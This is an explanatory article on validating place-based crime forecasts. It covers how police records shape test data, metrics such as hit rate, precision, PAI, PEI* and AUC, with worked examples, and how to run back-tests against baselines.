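# Validating crime forecasts: hit rates, statistical tests and the limits of recorded crime

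## What a crime forecast claims and what it is checked against

A place-based crime forecast lists small areas where the forecaster estimates that crime is more likely than elsewhere during a coming period. Police forces mostly use these lists to decide where to send patrols. This practice is usually called predictive policing. Predictive policing also includes person-based prediction, which produces risk scores for individuals, but a place-based forecast contains only locations and dates.

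Police have always made such forecasts informally, as when a sergeant sends extra officers to streets he considers trouble. Computer versions arrived around 2009, according to the law professor Andrew Ferguson in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), part of a workshop's proceedings. The first products covered burglary and theft, and later ones added robbery, assault and gun crime. Many of the early programmes have since ended or changed form. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a policy essay from July 2026, reports that stand-alone products have largely receded and that companies sell prediction as part of larger police software packages. A police force that buys such a package still needs to know whether the forecasts are any good.

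### The parts of a forecast

Before anyone can produce or check a forecast, someone has to decide how to divide the city into small areas called cells, how long the forecast period lasts, which crimes count, and how much of the map the forecaster may mark. A cell is usually a grid square, but sometimes a hexagon or a stretch of street between two junctions. The period can be a patrol shift, a day or a month.

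The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, specified all of this for Portland, Oregon, in its *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, a contest it ran in 2016 and 2017. Contestants could choose any shape of cell, but the cells had to be equal in size (except at the city's edge) and measure between 62,500 and 360,000 square feet, equivalent to squares with sides of 250 to 600 feet. They could forecast burglary, street crime, motor vehicle theft, or all calls to the police combined, for periods from one week to three months. They had to mark between a quarter and three quarters of a square mile, out of a total of about 148 square miles. With the largest cells allowed, this meant dividing Portland into about 11,400 cells and marking between 20 and 58 of them.

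A forecaster who marks a cell is claiming only that it has a higher risk of crime than the unmarked cells. Adepeju, Rosser and Cheng (2016) point out in *Novel evaluation metrics for sparse spatio-temporal point process hotspot predictions* that most city streets have no crime on any given day, so a forecaster who marks fifty cells for tomorrow does not expect fifty crimes. Most models compute a risk figure for every cell in the city, and the marked cells are the highest-ranked ones, up to the number that patrols can cover. The number of marked cells therefore depends on staffing as much as on crime.

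### Ways to produce the list

The simplest method is to count recorded crimes, meaning the offences that police entered in their records, not all the offences that happened. An analyst adds up how many fell in each cell over a period such as the past year and marks the cells with the most. The method assumes that places with a lot of crime in the past will go on having it for some time. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) gives this as the justification for hot-spot policing generally. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe suggested at the National Academies workshop that crime persists because some places present more opportunities for it than others, and that it stays high there until the opportunities change. A drawback of counting is that the results depend heavily on where the cell borders fall. If a border runs down the middle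 of a road, five burglaries just across the street add nothing to a cell's count.

Kernel density maps remove the hard borders. The analyst replaces each crime with a small smooth hill that peaks where the crime took place, then adds the hills together. The sum is the familiar heat map, a continuous surface whose hot spots are the areas above a chosen threshold. According to *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), hot-spot tools, many of them of this type, were the most common kind of crime model. The analyst has to decide how wide to make the hills and how far back to go. Wide hills blur a single bad corner into a whole district, while narrow ones leave separate dots. Adepeju and colleagues used the latest 60 days and note that no general guidelines exist for choosing the period. Within that period, a crime from yesterday counts as much as one from eight weeks ago.

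In a self-exciting model, the age of a crime does matter. Seismologists developed these models for earthquakes, where one shock raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern. After a break-in, nearby houses are at higher risk for a time, perhaps because the same offenders return or because the neighbours have the same weak back doors. Criminologists call this near-repeat victimisation. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes the expected rate of crime at a given place and moment as the sum of a chronic background that varies by place and a triggered part that covers near-repeats and retaliation. Each new crime raises the triggered part nearby, and the effect then fades. The fitting procedure has to estimate how much of the past record belongs to each part. In the version that Adepeju and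 colleagues ran, a crime could trigger others for up to 60 days and within 300 metres. One of the early American tools that Ferguson described borrowed the same idea from seismology and produced maps with boxes 500 feet on each side.

Risk terrain models use the locations of features that may attract or shelter crime, such as bars, bus stops or vacant buildings. The modeller maps these features and marks the places where several lie close together. Ferguson describes the resulting picture of the city as a "terrain of overlapping risks" and gives the example of a petrol station that stays open late, where people gather and get into fights. The modeller still needs data on past crimes to find out which features go with more crime and how much weight to give each. These models appeal to police partly because they identify things police could change besides patrols, such as lighting.

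Neural networks build in the fewest assumptions about how crime works. A network is a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, over many passes through old data, until the outputs come close to what actually followed. For a crime forecast, the inputs might be each cell's count for each of the past several weeks, plus the day of the week, holidays and the weather, and the output is a figure for each cell in the next period. A network can pick up combinations of inputs that nobody thought to specify, but nobody can easily say why it ranked one street above another. Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Spatio-Temporal Statistical Models*, judge machine-learning models for data in space and time well suited to prediction, but limited where users need to know which inputs drove a result or how uncertain it is. Their remark covers such data in general and is not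 specific to crime.

These methods work differently, but each produces a ranking of cells, so a researcher can compare them by checking their rankings against the same map of later crimes. All of them learn from police records of past crimes, and in nearly every test the later crimes come from police records too.

### From event to test record

Suppose someone breaks into a house in an English town while the owners are away for the weekend, takes a laptop and the car keys, and drives off in the car. A mile away, a man is walking with a small bag of cocaine in his pocket. Both are crimes, but each counts in a test of a forecast only if it is recorded with an offence type, a date and a location.

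A crime can be recorded only after someone notices it. The owners will see the broken door when they get home on Sunday evening, but the theft of one tool from a crowded shed might go unnoticed for months. A passer-by may not notice the cocaine at all, because they see only a man out for a walk. The seller and the buyer know about it, but neither feels like a victim.

Then someone has to tell the police. The reporting rate is the share of offences that victims or witnesses report. The owners may report the offence because they want a record for their insurer, or leave it because they think the police will do nothing. Reporting habits differ between groups of people, and so between neighbourhoods, so the share of offences lost at this stage may vary across the map. The cocaine will hardly ever be reported, so the police will usually learn of it only if an officer stops and searches the man.

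Police do not record every reported offence as a crime. England and Wales have national rules for recording, which the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, explains in *Crime recording process*. A call normally becomes an incident log, and the police then decide whether to open a crime record. For an offence against a victim, they must open one if, on the balance of probability, the reported facts amount to a crime and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. In most cases the victim's belief that a crime occurred is enough. For an offence against the state, such as drug possession, the evidence must clearly establish each element of the offence before they record a crime. So a victim's report of a break-in normally produces a crime record, while a neighbour's suspicion of drug dealing produces at most an incident log.

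The recording rate, the share of reported offences that police record, is lower than the rules require, and the shortfall is larger for some offences than for others. Police may also cancel a crime after recording it, for example if the owner finds an item that was reported stolen. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the crime figures for England and Wales, warns that the street-level maps on police.uk, which appear sooner than the official statistics, are more likely to include crimes that police later cancel or transfer. Two researchers who test a forecast on the same month can therefore be using slightly different records for that month.

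Counting and classification rules also affect which crimes appear in the data. The weekend burglar committed a burglary and stole a car, but with one offender and one victim, the HMICFRS guidance has the police count a single crime. The general rule is to count the most serious offence, which here excludes the car theft, so anyone testing a forecast of vehicle theft will find nothing at that address. If the car had belonged to a lodger, there would have been two victims and two crimes. In Scotland, the police would in most cases record each offence separately. Categories also change over time. From April 2017 to March 2023, as the Office for National Statistics explains, police figures did not separate burglaries of homes from burglaries of sheds and other outbuildings, so a model trained on those years learns from both combined.

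The Portland contest checked forecasts against calls for service, which are requests and reports that came in to the police, rather than against crimes. The National Institute of Justice counted both priority burglary calls and reports of a prowler as burglary, so a call from a householder who heard footsteps in the garden could count even if there had been no break-in. Calls about vice, including drugs, counted as street crime, along with calls about assaults, robberies and shots fired. The organisers revised the list of call codes on 8 February 2017, two weeks before submissions opened, and removed one of the burglary codes.

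The record also needs a time. The owners left on Friday evening and came back on Sunday evening, so the break-in happened sometime in those 48 hours. An analyst who works with single days or shifts has to pick one, spread the crime over several, or discard it. The file has an exact time for the cocaine, but it is the time of the search, and the man might have had the bag on him since morning.

Finally, each crime needs a point on the map. A house has a fixed address, but the man with the cocaine carried it through a dozen cells and is recorded only in the one where he met the officer. Even when a crime has an address, the coordinates in a data file are often approximate. In the London and Chicago data that Adepeju and colleagues used, a large proportion of the crimes were placed at the centre of a grid square or the midpoint of a street segment. When cells are only 250 feet across, that can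 move a burglary into the neighbouring cell. The researchers also had to prevent their self-exciting model from using very narrow hills, because otherwise the calculation would not settle, and they suspected that this artificial stacking of points was the cause. Crimes with no usable location do not appear on the police.uk maps. The National Institute of Justice deleted calls at certain addresses, mostly police precincts and hospitals, presumably because many reports recorded there concern events that happened elsewhere.

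### Victim-reported and police-discovered offences

The burglary and the cocaine are examples of two kinds of crime data. Victim-reported offences are recorded because someone outside the police complained. Police-discovered offences, such as possession of drugs or a weapon, are recorded mainly because police went looking for them. If a force doubles its searches in one district, recorded drug offences there will probably rise even if drug use has not changed. The Office for National Statistics therefore treats drug and weapon possession figures as a measure of police activity, not of the level of crime.

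Some criticism of predictive policing misses this distinction. The R Street Institute essay, for example, makes the general claim that police data show where police have looked, not where crime is. That is close to true for drug possession but goes too far for burglary, since most burglary records begin with a householder's call, and the Office for National Statistics considers police figures for residential burglary reliable. Burglary data also have gaps, but these depend largely on who calls the police and much less on where police patrolled.

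Some developers have chosen their inputs with this in mind. The aftershock-type tool in Ferguson's account did not use arrest data, and Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that his team excluded arrests and other police-generated variables from its algorithm. This precaution matters most where a forecast sends officers to a cell, the officers find offences, and the new records go into the next forecast, creating a feedback loop. A broad crime category can undo the precaution. Portland's "street crime" category combined vice calls and robbery calls, and a forecaster scored on such a total cannot tell which part of it he got right.

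### What "accurate" can mean

When vendors or researchers call a forecast accurate, they nearly always mean that it matched later police records. To check this, someone counts how many of the crimes that police recorded in the forecast period fell inside the cells the forecast marked. The check uses existing data and takes little work, and anyone with the same files can repeat it.

A resident would more likely take the word to mean that the forecast matched later crime, whether or not anyone recorded it. Police records cannot fully show this because they omit some offences, known as the dark figure. If the owners of the burgled house never call the police, a forecast that marked their street was right but gets no credit. Missing offences can distort a ranking of cells when the missing share differs from place to place, because a cell with few recorded burglaries may only be one where people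 do not call the police. If records lacked half the burglaries in every cell, the worst cells would still rank worst. Checking whether the share differs takes evidence from outside the police, which is rarely detailed enough. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people directly what has happened to them, but the Office for National Statistics designed it mainly for national estimates, and its 31,000 or so interviews a year are too few to map crime in cells a few hundred feet wide.

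A police chief mainly cares whether acting on the forecast reduces crime. *Keeping Score* (2019) defines predictive analytics in policing as describing crime patterns across time and space and, separately, using that knowledge for prevention. Ratcliffe made much the same point at the workshop, saying that the prediction has to be accurate and the police response has to work. Even a perfect forecast achieves nothing if the officers who follow it deter nobody, though effective patrols may do some good with a rough one. Testing whether the patrols reduce crime requires comparing places that got extra patrols with similar places that did not. Ratcliffe would add that the fair comparison is with what police already do, since a city without a forecast would still have policing.

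These meanings can conflict. Suppose the forecast marks the owners' street, a patrol car parks there on Saturday night, and the burglar walks on. The patrol has prevented a crime, but no crime is recorded, so the forecast counts as a miss. If the officers then stop the man with the cocaine, they record a drug offence in the same cell, and a forecast of drug crime looks right partly because they were there to find it.

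## How forecasts are scored: hit rate, precision and area-based indices

Suppose a city is divided into 400 equal cells. A forecaster marks 20 of them for the coming month, during which police record 200 crimes. Forty of the crimes fall in 14 of the marked cells, and the other six marked cells have none. Across the whole city, 120 cells have at least one crime. The 20 cells with the most crimes have 100 in total, and the other 100 cells have one each.

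Nearly all the common scores are calculated from counts like these. They differ mainly in whether they compare the forecaster's 40 crimes with all the crime in the city, the area marked, or the best possible result.

### Hit rate and precision

The hit rate is the share of later recorded crimes that fall in the marked cells:

hit rate = n / N = 40 / 200 = 20%

The hit rate is n/N, where n is the number of crimes in the marked cells and N is the number in the whole city. It is called sensitivity in statistics and recall in machine learning. *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is* (White and Hunt, 2022) reports that before 2008 people mainly judged hot-spot maps by looking at them and calculating a hit rate. A commander still needs the hit rate to know what share of recorded crime is within reach of the patrols.

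Anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by marking the entire city, so a hit rate means little without the coverage, the marked share of the area. Here the coverage is 20 cells out of 400, or 5%. Twenty cells picked at random would catch about 5% of the crimes, so this forecast caught about four times as many as a random pick would.

Some studies count cells instead of crimes. They record only whether each cell had a crime and compute recall from that. In the example, the forecast marked 14 of the 120 cells that had a crime, so recall by cell is 12%, although the hit rate is 20%. The two differ because recall by cell counts a cell with eight burglaries the same as a cell with one.

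Precision looks at the marked cells alone:

precision = marked cells with a crime / marked cells = 14 / 20 = 70%

Precision matters most to the officers who follow the list. Mohler and Porter (2017), in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, suggest that researchers consider it because false alarms can reduce officers' support for predictive policing. Precision should be compared with the base rate. In this city, 30% of all cells had a crime that month, so choosing cells at random would have given a precision of about 30%.

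Precision also depends heavily on the length of the forecast period. If the force judges the same 20 cells day by day, 40 crimes in 30 days averages about 1.3 a day, so on a typical day at most about 7% of the marked cells have a crime. The forecast is unchanged, and its hit rate over the month is still 20%. Precision for single short-term predictions, such as the figure from an audit in Plainfield, New Jersey, tends to be low for the same reason.

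Another cell-based score, "predictive accuracy", has a name that makes it sound better than it is. It is the share of all cells that the forecaster classified correctly. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime and new methods for measuring their accuracy* (Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues, 2020) lists several studies that used it. In the example, the correctly classified cells are the 14 marked cells with a crime and the 274 unmarked cells without one, which gives a score of 72%. A forecaster who marks nothing would score 70%, or 99% on a night when only four cells have a crime.

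### The predictive accuracy index

The hit rate does not account for how much ground the police have to cover. In 2004 Kate Bowers and colleagues proposed the search efficiency rate, which divides the number of crimes that fall in the marked area by the size of that area in square kilometres. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, objected that it does not allow comparisons between study areas of different sizes. In their example, two study areas of 10 and 50 square kilometres have the same amount of crime, and a forecast in each scores 20 crimes per square kilometre marked. Despite the equal scores, the forecast for the larger area narrows the search much further.

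Chainey and colleagues therefore divided the hit rate by the coverage and named the result the prediction accuracy index, usually now the predictive accuracy index or PAI:

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Here a is the marked area and A is the whole area. The PAI is also a ratio of crime densities. The marked cells average two crimes each and the city averages half a crime per cell, so crime is four times as dense in the marked cells as in the city overall. Marking the whole city gives a PAI of 1, and marking cells at random also gives 1 on average. Capturing a quarter of the crimes in half of the area gives 0.5, which is worse than chance.

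The index is easy to compute, and White and Hunt describe it as still the dominant measure in practice. Problems arise when two forecasters mark areas of different total size.

### How marking less raises the PAI

If the forecaster in the example marks only the cell he is surest of, and that cell turns out to have eight crimes, the hit rate falls from 20% to 4%. Coverage falls by a larger factor, from 5% to 0.25%, so the PAI quadruples from 4 to 16. Yet patrols that follow this forecast will be near eight crimes instead of 40.

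When cells are equal in size, marking one more raises the PAI only if the new cell has more crimes than the average of those already marked. A competent forecaster marks the densest cells first, so each further cell usually lowers the PAI. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented town that has 15 hot spots. A model that finds only the worst one, with 1% of the area and 10% of the crime, scores 10. A model that finds the worst three, with 3% of the area and 27% of the crime, scores 9, even though it finds two more hot spots.

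A researcher can inflate the PAI without meaning to mislead. Software set to maximise the PAI, with the marked area left free, will tend to shrink that area to the minimum. Mohler and Porter built their method for the Portland contest to maximise the PAI, and used the smallest cells the rules allowed. One of their models scored 29.5 for a week of burglary by catching one burglary out of 20. Catching two would have scored 59, and catching none would have scored zero, so with so few crimes a large PAI can rest on a single event.

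The PAI also has a ceiling of 1 divided by the coverage, because a forecast cannot catch more than 100% of the crimes. At 20% coverage, the ceiling is 5. When Adepeju and colleagues tested a self-exciting model on shoplifting in the London borough of Camden, it caught 91.5% of the crimes at that coverage, for a PAI of 4.58. That score is close to the maximum but far below the 29.5 for catching one burglary in 20.

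Published scores are therefore hard to compare. A table in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling* lists PAI values from 1.71 for car theft to 41.04 for robbery. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between crimes and places, but readers cannot tell how much without knowing the coverage behind each figure. Even in the original London study, Chainey and colleagues compared mapping methods without holding the marked area equal. One method marked whatever ground its ellipses enclosed, while others marked the top of five shading classes. Part of any difference in PAI between the methods could come from the size of their hot spots.

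### Comparing with the past and with hindsight

Ned Levine, the developer of the crime-mapping program CrimeStat, proposed another index in a 2008 comment on the London study. His recapture rate index (RRI) compares the marked cells with their own past:

RRI = (n₂ / n₁) / (N₂ / N₁)

Subscript 1 stands for the earlier period, whose records the forecaster used, and 2 for the later one. Suppose 100 of the city's 250 crimes in the earlier month were in the 20 marked cells. In the later month, the count in those cells was 40% of what it had been (40 against 100), while the city's was 80% (200 against 250), so the RRI is 0.5. This means the cells' share of the city's crime halved, from 40% to 20%.

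Some drop is normal, because a forecaster who picks the cells with the highest counts will pick some that merely had a bad month, and their counts will then fall. The index is useful for judging whether hot spots last, but it can badly mislead as a measure of accuracy. Cells picked at random would hold about 5% of crime in both months and score about 1, twice the score of the forecast in the example.

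The prediction efficiency index (PEI) and its variant PEI* both compare the forecast's PAI with the PAI of a map drawn in hindsight. They differ only in how much area the hindsight map may cover. For the PEI, the analyst applies the forecaster's marking rule to the later crimes, and the rule may select more or fewer cells than it did for the forecast. For the PEI*, the hindsight map covers exactly as much area as the forecaster marked.

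Suppose the forecaster's rule was to mark every cell with four or more crimes, which gave 20 cells from the earlier month. Applied to the later month, the rule selects only 16 cells, with 88 crimes. Their PAI is 0.44 / 0.04 = 11, so the PEI is 4 / 11, or 36%. For the PEI*, the analyst takes the best 20 cells, which held 100 crimes and have a PAI of 10. The result is 4 / 10, or 40%. Because the areas are now equal they cancel out, and the formula shrinks to a ratio of crimes:

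PEI* = n / n* = 40 / 100 = 40%

where n* is the largest number of crimes that anyone could have caught in the same area.

White, Hunt and Green (2023), in *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices*, argue for the PEI* because it is operationally realistic. A force with patrols for 20 cells learns little from a comparison with a map of 16 or 35 cells. If the cells are equal in area, n* is simply the number of later crimes in the 20 cells that had the most. For unequal cells, White and Hunt sort by crimes per unit of area and fill the permitted area from the top, counting a fraction of the last cell if it does not fit. Some authors write PEI for the fixed-area index, as Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) do in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods*, so it helps to check which version a study used.

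A PEI* of 40% is better than it sounds, because the hindsight benchmark includes luck, which makes 100% an unrealistic target. If the 200 crimes had landed on the 400 cells at random, some cells would still have had two or three of them, and the best 20 would have held about 46. Any 20 cells chosen in advance would have been expected to contain only ten. The best possible forecast in that city would therefore score around 22%, with the shortfall due entirely to chance. This shortfall tends to be larger for rarer crimes. White and Hunt also raise the practical objection that the best cells in hindsight may be scattered across the city, whereas a department might prefer a clustered set that is easier to patrol.

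The PEI* also leaves forecasters an incentive to choose an area that raises their score. If the worst cell in the city held ten crimes, a forecaster who marked one cell with eight would score 80%, while one who marked the whole city would score 100%. Flaxman and colleagues noticed that Portland had only about 15 burglaries a week, so a map drawn in hindsight could cover them all within the permitted area. In that case n* equals N, the PEI* equals the hit rate, and marking more ground cannot lower the score. Flaxman and colleagues marked as much as the rules allowed, whereas Mohler and Porter marked as little as possible in the same contest.

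### Penalties and weights

Flaxman and colleagues point out that the PAI contains a hidden exchange rate: halving the marked area counts for as much as doubling the share of crimes caught. Joshi and colleagues let the user change that rate. Their penalised predictive accuracy index (PPAI) puts an exponent on the coverage:

PPAI = (n / N) / (a / A)^α

With α = 1 this is the ordinary PAI, and with α = 0 it is the hit rate. Values in between reward a small marked area less than the ordinary PAI does. At α = 0.5 the 20-cell forecast scores 0.89 and the one-cell forecast 0.80, so the 20-cell forecast ranks first again, as a police force would probably want.

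Choosing α is difficult. Joshi and colleagues offer two methods, one of which sets it equal to the forecast's own hit rate. This penalizes the one-cell forecast, which scores 0.05 compared with 0.36 for the 20-cell forecast. But a forecast that marks the entire city scores higher than either, at 1, because its hit rate and coverage are both 1.

Their other way of choosing α starts from how much of the area the force can patrol. If that is 2%, the analyst searches for the α at which the score peaks when the best hot spots adding up to 2% are marked. In the town with 15 hot spots, that α is 0.9, and the model with three hot spots then scores slightly higher than the model with one (6.34 against 6.31). This is more sensible, though a force that already knows it can patrol 2% could ask every forecaster to mark 2%.

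Here is how the scores change with the number of marked cells in the 400-cell city:

| | 20 cells marked | 1 cell marked | All 400 marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes caught | 40 | 8 | 200 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 4% | 100% |
| Precision | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| PAI | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| PEI* | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| PPAI with α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The 20-cell forecast is the only one of the three that a police force would be likely to use, but it does not have the best score in any row. With these numbers, no value of α gives it the highest PPAI. The whole-city forecast scores highest when α is below about 0.54, and the one-cell forecast does when α is above that.

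The solution is to set the coverage before anyone makes a forecast, which mostly removes the argument over which index is best. Mohler and Porter note that the PAI and PEI differ only when the marked area can vary. On the same map, with the same crimes and the same area, the hit rate, PAI and PEI* are all n multiplied by a constant, so they rank competing forecasts in the same order.

Joshi and colleagues also suggest giving each kind of outcome a value and averaging over all the cells, which is called expected utility. In their illustration, a correct call scores +1, a false alarm −0.5 and a missed cell −1. This makes the user's priorities explicit, but their effect on the forecast is not obvious from the values alone. With these values, marking a cell improves the expected score only if the chance of a crime there is above 43%, so a forecast for a single night might mark no cells. The values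 would have to come from the force and the community, and Joshi and colleagues accept that they are subjective.

### Area or street length

The a and A in the PAI are normally measured in square miles or square kilometres. Drawve and Wooditch (2019), in *A research note on the methodological and theoretical considerations for assessing crime forecasting*, argue that street length or the number of street segments better reflects how police use a forecast in practice. Officers travel along streets, and a square mile of parkland takes less patrolling than a square mile of city centre.

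The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose 100 of the 400 cells are lake and forest. Counting them gives the forecaster credit for leaving out cells that nobody would have marked. If the analyst excludes them, the coverage rises from 5% to 6.7% and the PAI falls from 4 to 3. If the marked cells are in the centre, where streets are dense, they might contain 10% of the city's street length. Measuring coverage by street length would then give a PAI of 2.

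Adepeju and colleagues found some evidence of how much empty ground can affect the PAI. One of their baselines picked cells at random, but only from cells where police had recorded that type of crime at least once. At 20% coverage in Camden, this baseline had a PAI of 1.20 for burglary and 4.08 for shoplifting. Shops occupy a small part of the borough, so choosing cells that contain shops is enough to get most of the maximum possible score. A model with a PAI of 4 for shoplifting there, at that coverage, would do no better than the random baseline.

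Street length is not right for every purpose either. It suits a force whose patrol costs depend on distance, but a force that parks a car in each marked cell for 15 minutes spends the same on every cell, however long its streets are. Area has the advantage that anyone with a map can compute it. White and Hunt report that no standard unit exists, and their notation gives each place a "size", which can be its area or its street length. But an analyst cannot compare a PAI based on area with one based on length.

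### Curves and the area under them

Comparing methods at the same coverage level is fair, but a different method may do best at another level. To compare them at every level, the analyst ranks the cells from most to least risky, works down the list, and plots the share of crimes caught so far against the share of the area marked so far. In the tests by Adepeju and colleagues, the self-exciting model caught around 50% more shoplifting in Camden than the kernel density map at about 6% coverage, but by 30% the methods had nearly converged. For burglary in South Chicago, the self-exciting model led at most coverage levels but not at the lowest ones, which a small force might care about.

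A similar measure is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is common in medicine. It plots the share of cells with a crime that the forecaster marked against the false positive rate, the share of crime-free cells marked by mistake. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen cell with a crime ranks above a randomly chosen cell without one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

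A forecast can have a high AUC but low precision when crimes are rare. Suppose that on one night only four cells in the 400-cell city have a crime, and the model ranked those cells 10th, 20th, 30th and 40th. The AUC is 0.94 because nearly all of the 396 quiet cells rank below them. But to catch all four, the force must mark 40 cells, 36 of which will be quiet, so precision is 10%. Marking only the top 20 catches two crimes, and precision is still 10%.

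The two figures differ because they divide the false alarms by different things. Thirty-six false alarms are only 9% of the 396 quiet cells, which looks excellent on an ROC curve, but they are 90% of the cells that officers visit. In general,

precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

where R is the share of crime cells marked, F the false positive rate and b the base rate. On this night R is 1, F is 0.09 and b is 0.01. If the base rate were 30%, as it was for the whole month, the same R and F would give a precision above 80%. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it cannot warn anyone about this.

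In *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, Wheeler ranked 4,831 small census areas of London by their assaults from 2008 to 2017 and checked the ranking against 147 homicides from 2018 to February 2019. The AUC was 0.66, clearly better than chance, while ranking by past homicides did hardly better than chance. But an AUC covers the whole list, including thousands of areas that would never get an extra patrol. At the top of the list, where a police force would work, the PAI was only about 3 to 5 for the first 30 areas and about 3 for the first 150. That is roughly three to five homicides in 30 areas and 14 in 150, over 14 months. Wheeler doubts that this justifies hot-spot policing, which depends on concentrating effort in a few places.

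### Scoring probabilities

All the scores so far need only a ranking or a list of marked cells. Some models go further and give each cell a probability, and a user may want to know whether a stated 70% really means 70%. Joshi and colleagues recommend the average logarithmic score for this, which they trace to a 1952 proposal by I. J. Good:

ALS = (1 / K) × Σ log pᵢ

K is the number of observations, and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to what happened in observation i. The score is zero if every pᵢ is 1, and negative otherwise.

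Suppose two forecasters mark the same 20 cells, one giving each cell a 70% chance of a crime and the other giving each 99%. If 14 of the cells have a crime, the forecasters' hit rates, precision and PAI are identical, but their average logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are −0.61 for the cautious forecaster and −1.39 for the overconfident one. The overconfident forecaster scores lower because it gave each of the six cells without a crime only a 1% chance of having none. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

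Unlike with the PAI, forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they actually believe, so there is no equivalent of the one-cell trick. However, the score is not much use for briefing a police chief. Adepeju and colleagues decided against likelihood scores of this kind because the numbers have no absolute meaning. A score of −0.61 is better than −1.39 on the same data, but there is no way to tell whether it is good. The score also covers the whole map unless the analyst restricts it, so thousands of quiet cells can outweigh the few that patrols would visit. It does not work for a model that only sorts cells into hot and not hot.

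### How compact and how changeable the cells are

Two forecasts with the same hit rate may differ in how easy they are to patrol. Twenty adjoining cells make one beat, whereas 20 scattered ones mean a lot of driving. An old measure of this divides the area of the hot spots by their perimeter, but the result depends on the size of the cells and of the city. Adepeju and colleagues adapted the clumpiness index from landscape ecology instead. It starts from G, the share of the marked cells' shared edges that border another marked cell, and compares it with P, the share of the area marked. When G is at least as large as P, the index is

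CI = (G − P) / (1 − P)

A slightly different formula applies to more scattered maps. The index runs from −1, for a chequerboard, to 1, for complete clustering.

Their dynamic variability index measures how much the list changes from one day to the next. It is the share of today's marked cells that were not marked yesterday. If five of 20 cells are new, the index is 25%.

In their results, the more accurate forecasts were often less convenient to patrol. For burglary in Camden at 20% coverage, the self-exciting model captured 47% of crimes and the kernel density map 39%. But the self-exciting model's cells were far more scattered, with a clumpiness of 0.02 against 0.50 for the kernel map. A police force would have to decide whether capturing more crimes justifies the extra travel between cells.

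For vehicle theft in South Chicago, the self-exciting model had a variability of zero, meaning it marked the same cells on all 100 test days, even though it is meant to react to recent crimes. It still had the highest hit rate of the four methods, at just under 40%. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the variability index on its own, since a good model should change its list of cells if crime moves. A stable list is easier for officers to learn, and it may mean the force doesn't need a new forecast every day.

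### Choosing a measure

For a force that knows how many cells it can patrol, the most useful figure is the hit rate at that coverage, which is the share of recorded crime that patrols could be near. If precision is calculated for the length of a real shift and reported with the base rate, officers can use it to judge how often to expect a crime in the cells they visit.

The PAI shows how concentrated crime is in the marked cells compared with the rest of the city. PAI values from different cities are comparable only if the coverage and the denominator match. The PEI* gives developers an upper limit on how much a forecast could improve, though part of that gap is due to chance. The recapture rate index shows whether last year's hot spots are still hot, so it is the one to use before committing to a slow, fixed intervention such as better street lighting.

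The AUC is of some use to a planner who has to divide resources over the whole city rather than just a short list of cells. The logarithmic score suits insurers or researchers who need the actual probabilities. The clumpiness and variability indices concern patrolling, and can supplement a hit rate but not replace it.

Studies increasingly report several of these measures together. *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities* tests one neural network in eight cities in China, the United States and Canada, and scores it by precision, hit rate, PAI and a PEI. White, Hunt and Green likewise recommend the PEI* only in combination with other measures. If a vendor supplies a single number, the first thing to ask is what share of the map was marked to get it.

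## Back-tests on past records: baselines, competitions and model comparisons

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old records as if the later ones did not exist yet. An analyst might give a model the burglary records up to the end of 2024, use it to mark cells for the first week of 2025, and count how many of that week's burglaries fell in those cells. Most published accuracy figures come from back-tests, but they are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes usually make the model look better than it is.

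### Running a back-test

The analyst fixes the cells, the coverage, the forecast period and the type of crime before seeing any results. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to try several cell sizes and report the one that suits the model. Police practice is a reasonable guide to these choices. Adepeju and colleagues used cells 250 metres wide because officers in Camden told them that size was workable, and forecast one day at a time because Camden's patrols get their tasks daily.

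The analyst next divides the records by date into three periods. The first, say 2020 to 2023, is for training the model. The second, 2024, is for tuning, which means choosing the settings that training does not set, such as the width of the hills in a kernel density map. The third, 2025, is for testing, and the analyst does not use it until the settings are final.

The test then rolls forward one week at a time. For the first week of 2025, the model may use only records that police had at the end of 2024. It marks its cells, and the analyst scores them and adds that week's crimes to the records the model can use for the second week. By the end of the year there are 52 scores, so the result depends less on luck than a single week's score would.

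A study can average its weekly hit rates or calculate a single rate from all the crimes together. Suppose a forecast correctly predicts one of two burglaries in a quiet week and four of 20 in a busy one. The average of the two hit rates is 35%, but the overall rate is 23%, or five burglaries out of 22. Averaging gives a quiet week as much weight as a busy one, so a study should state which figure it reports.

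### Choosing a baseline

A hit rate of 40% means little until it is compared with a simpler method's hit rate on the same task. The weakest baseline marks cells at random. Adepeju and colleagues' random baseline is harder to beat because it marks only cells with past crime. A plain count, which marks the cells with the most crimes over the past year or more, is even harder to beat. A police analyst can produce one in a spreadsheet, so it is the fairest measure of what a complicated model adds.

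The analyst should tune the baseline too, by trying counts over several periods on the tuning data and keeping the best. A count over the past month may do much worse than one over three years, particularly for burglary, where most cells have none in a given month. Even with the best period, many cells will tie on one or two burglaries, so the analyst needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the cell with the most recent burglary.

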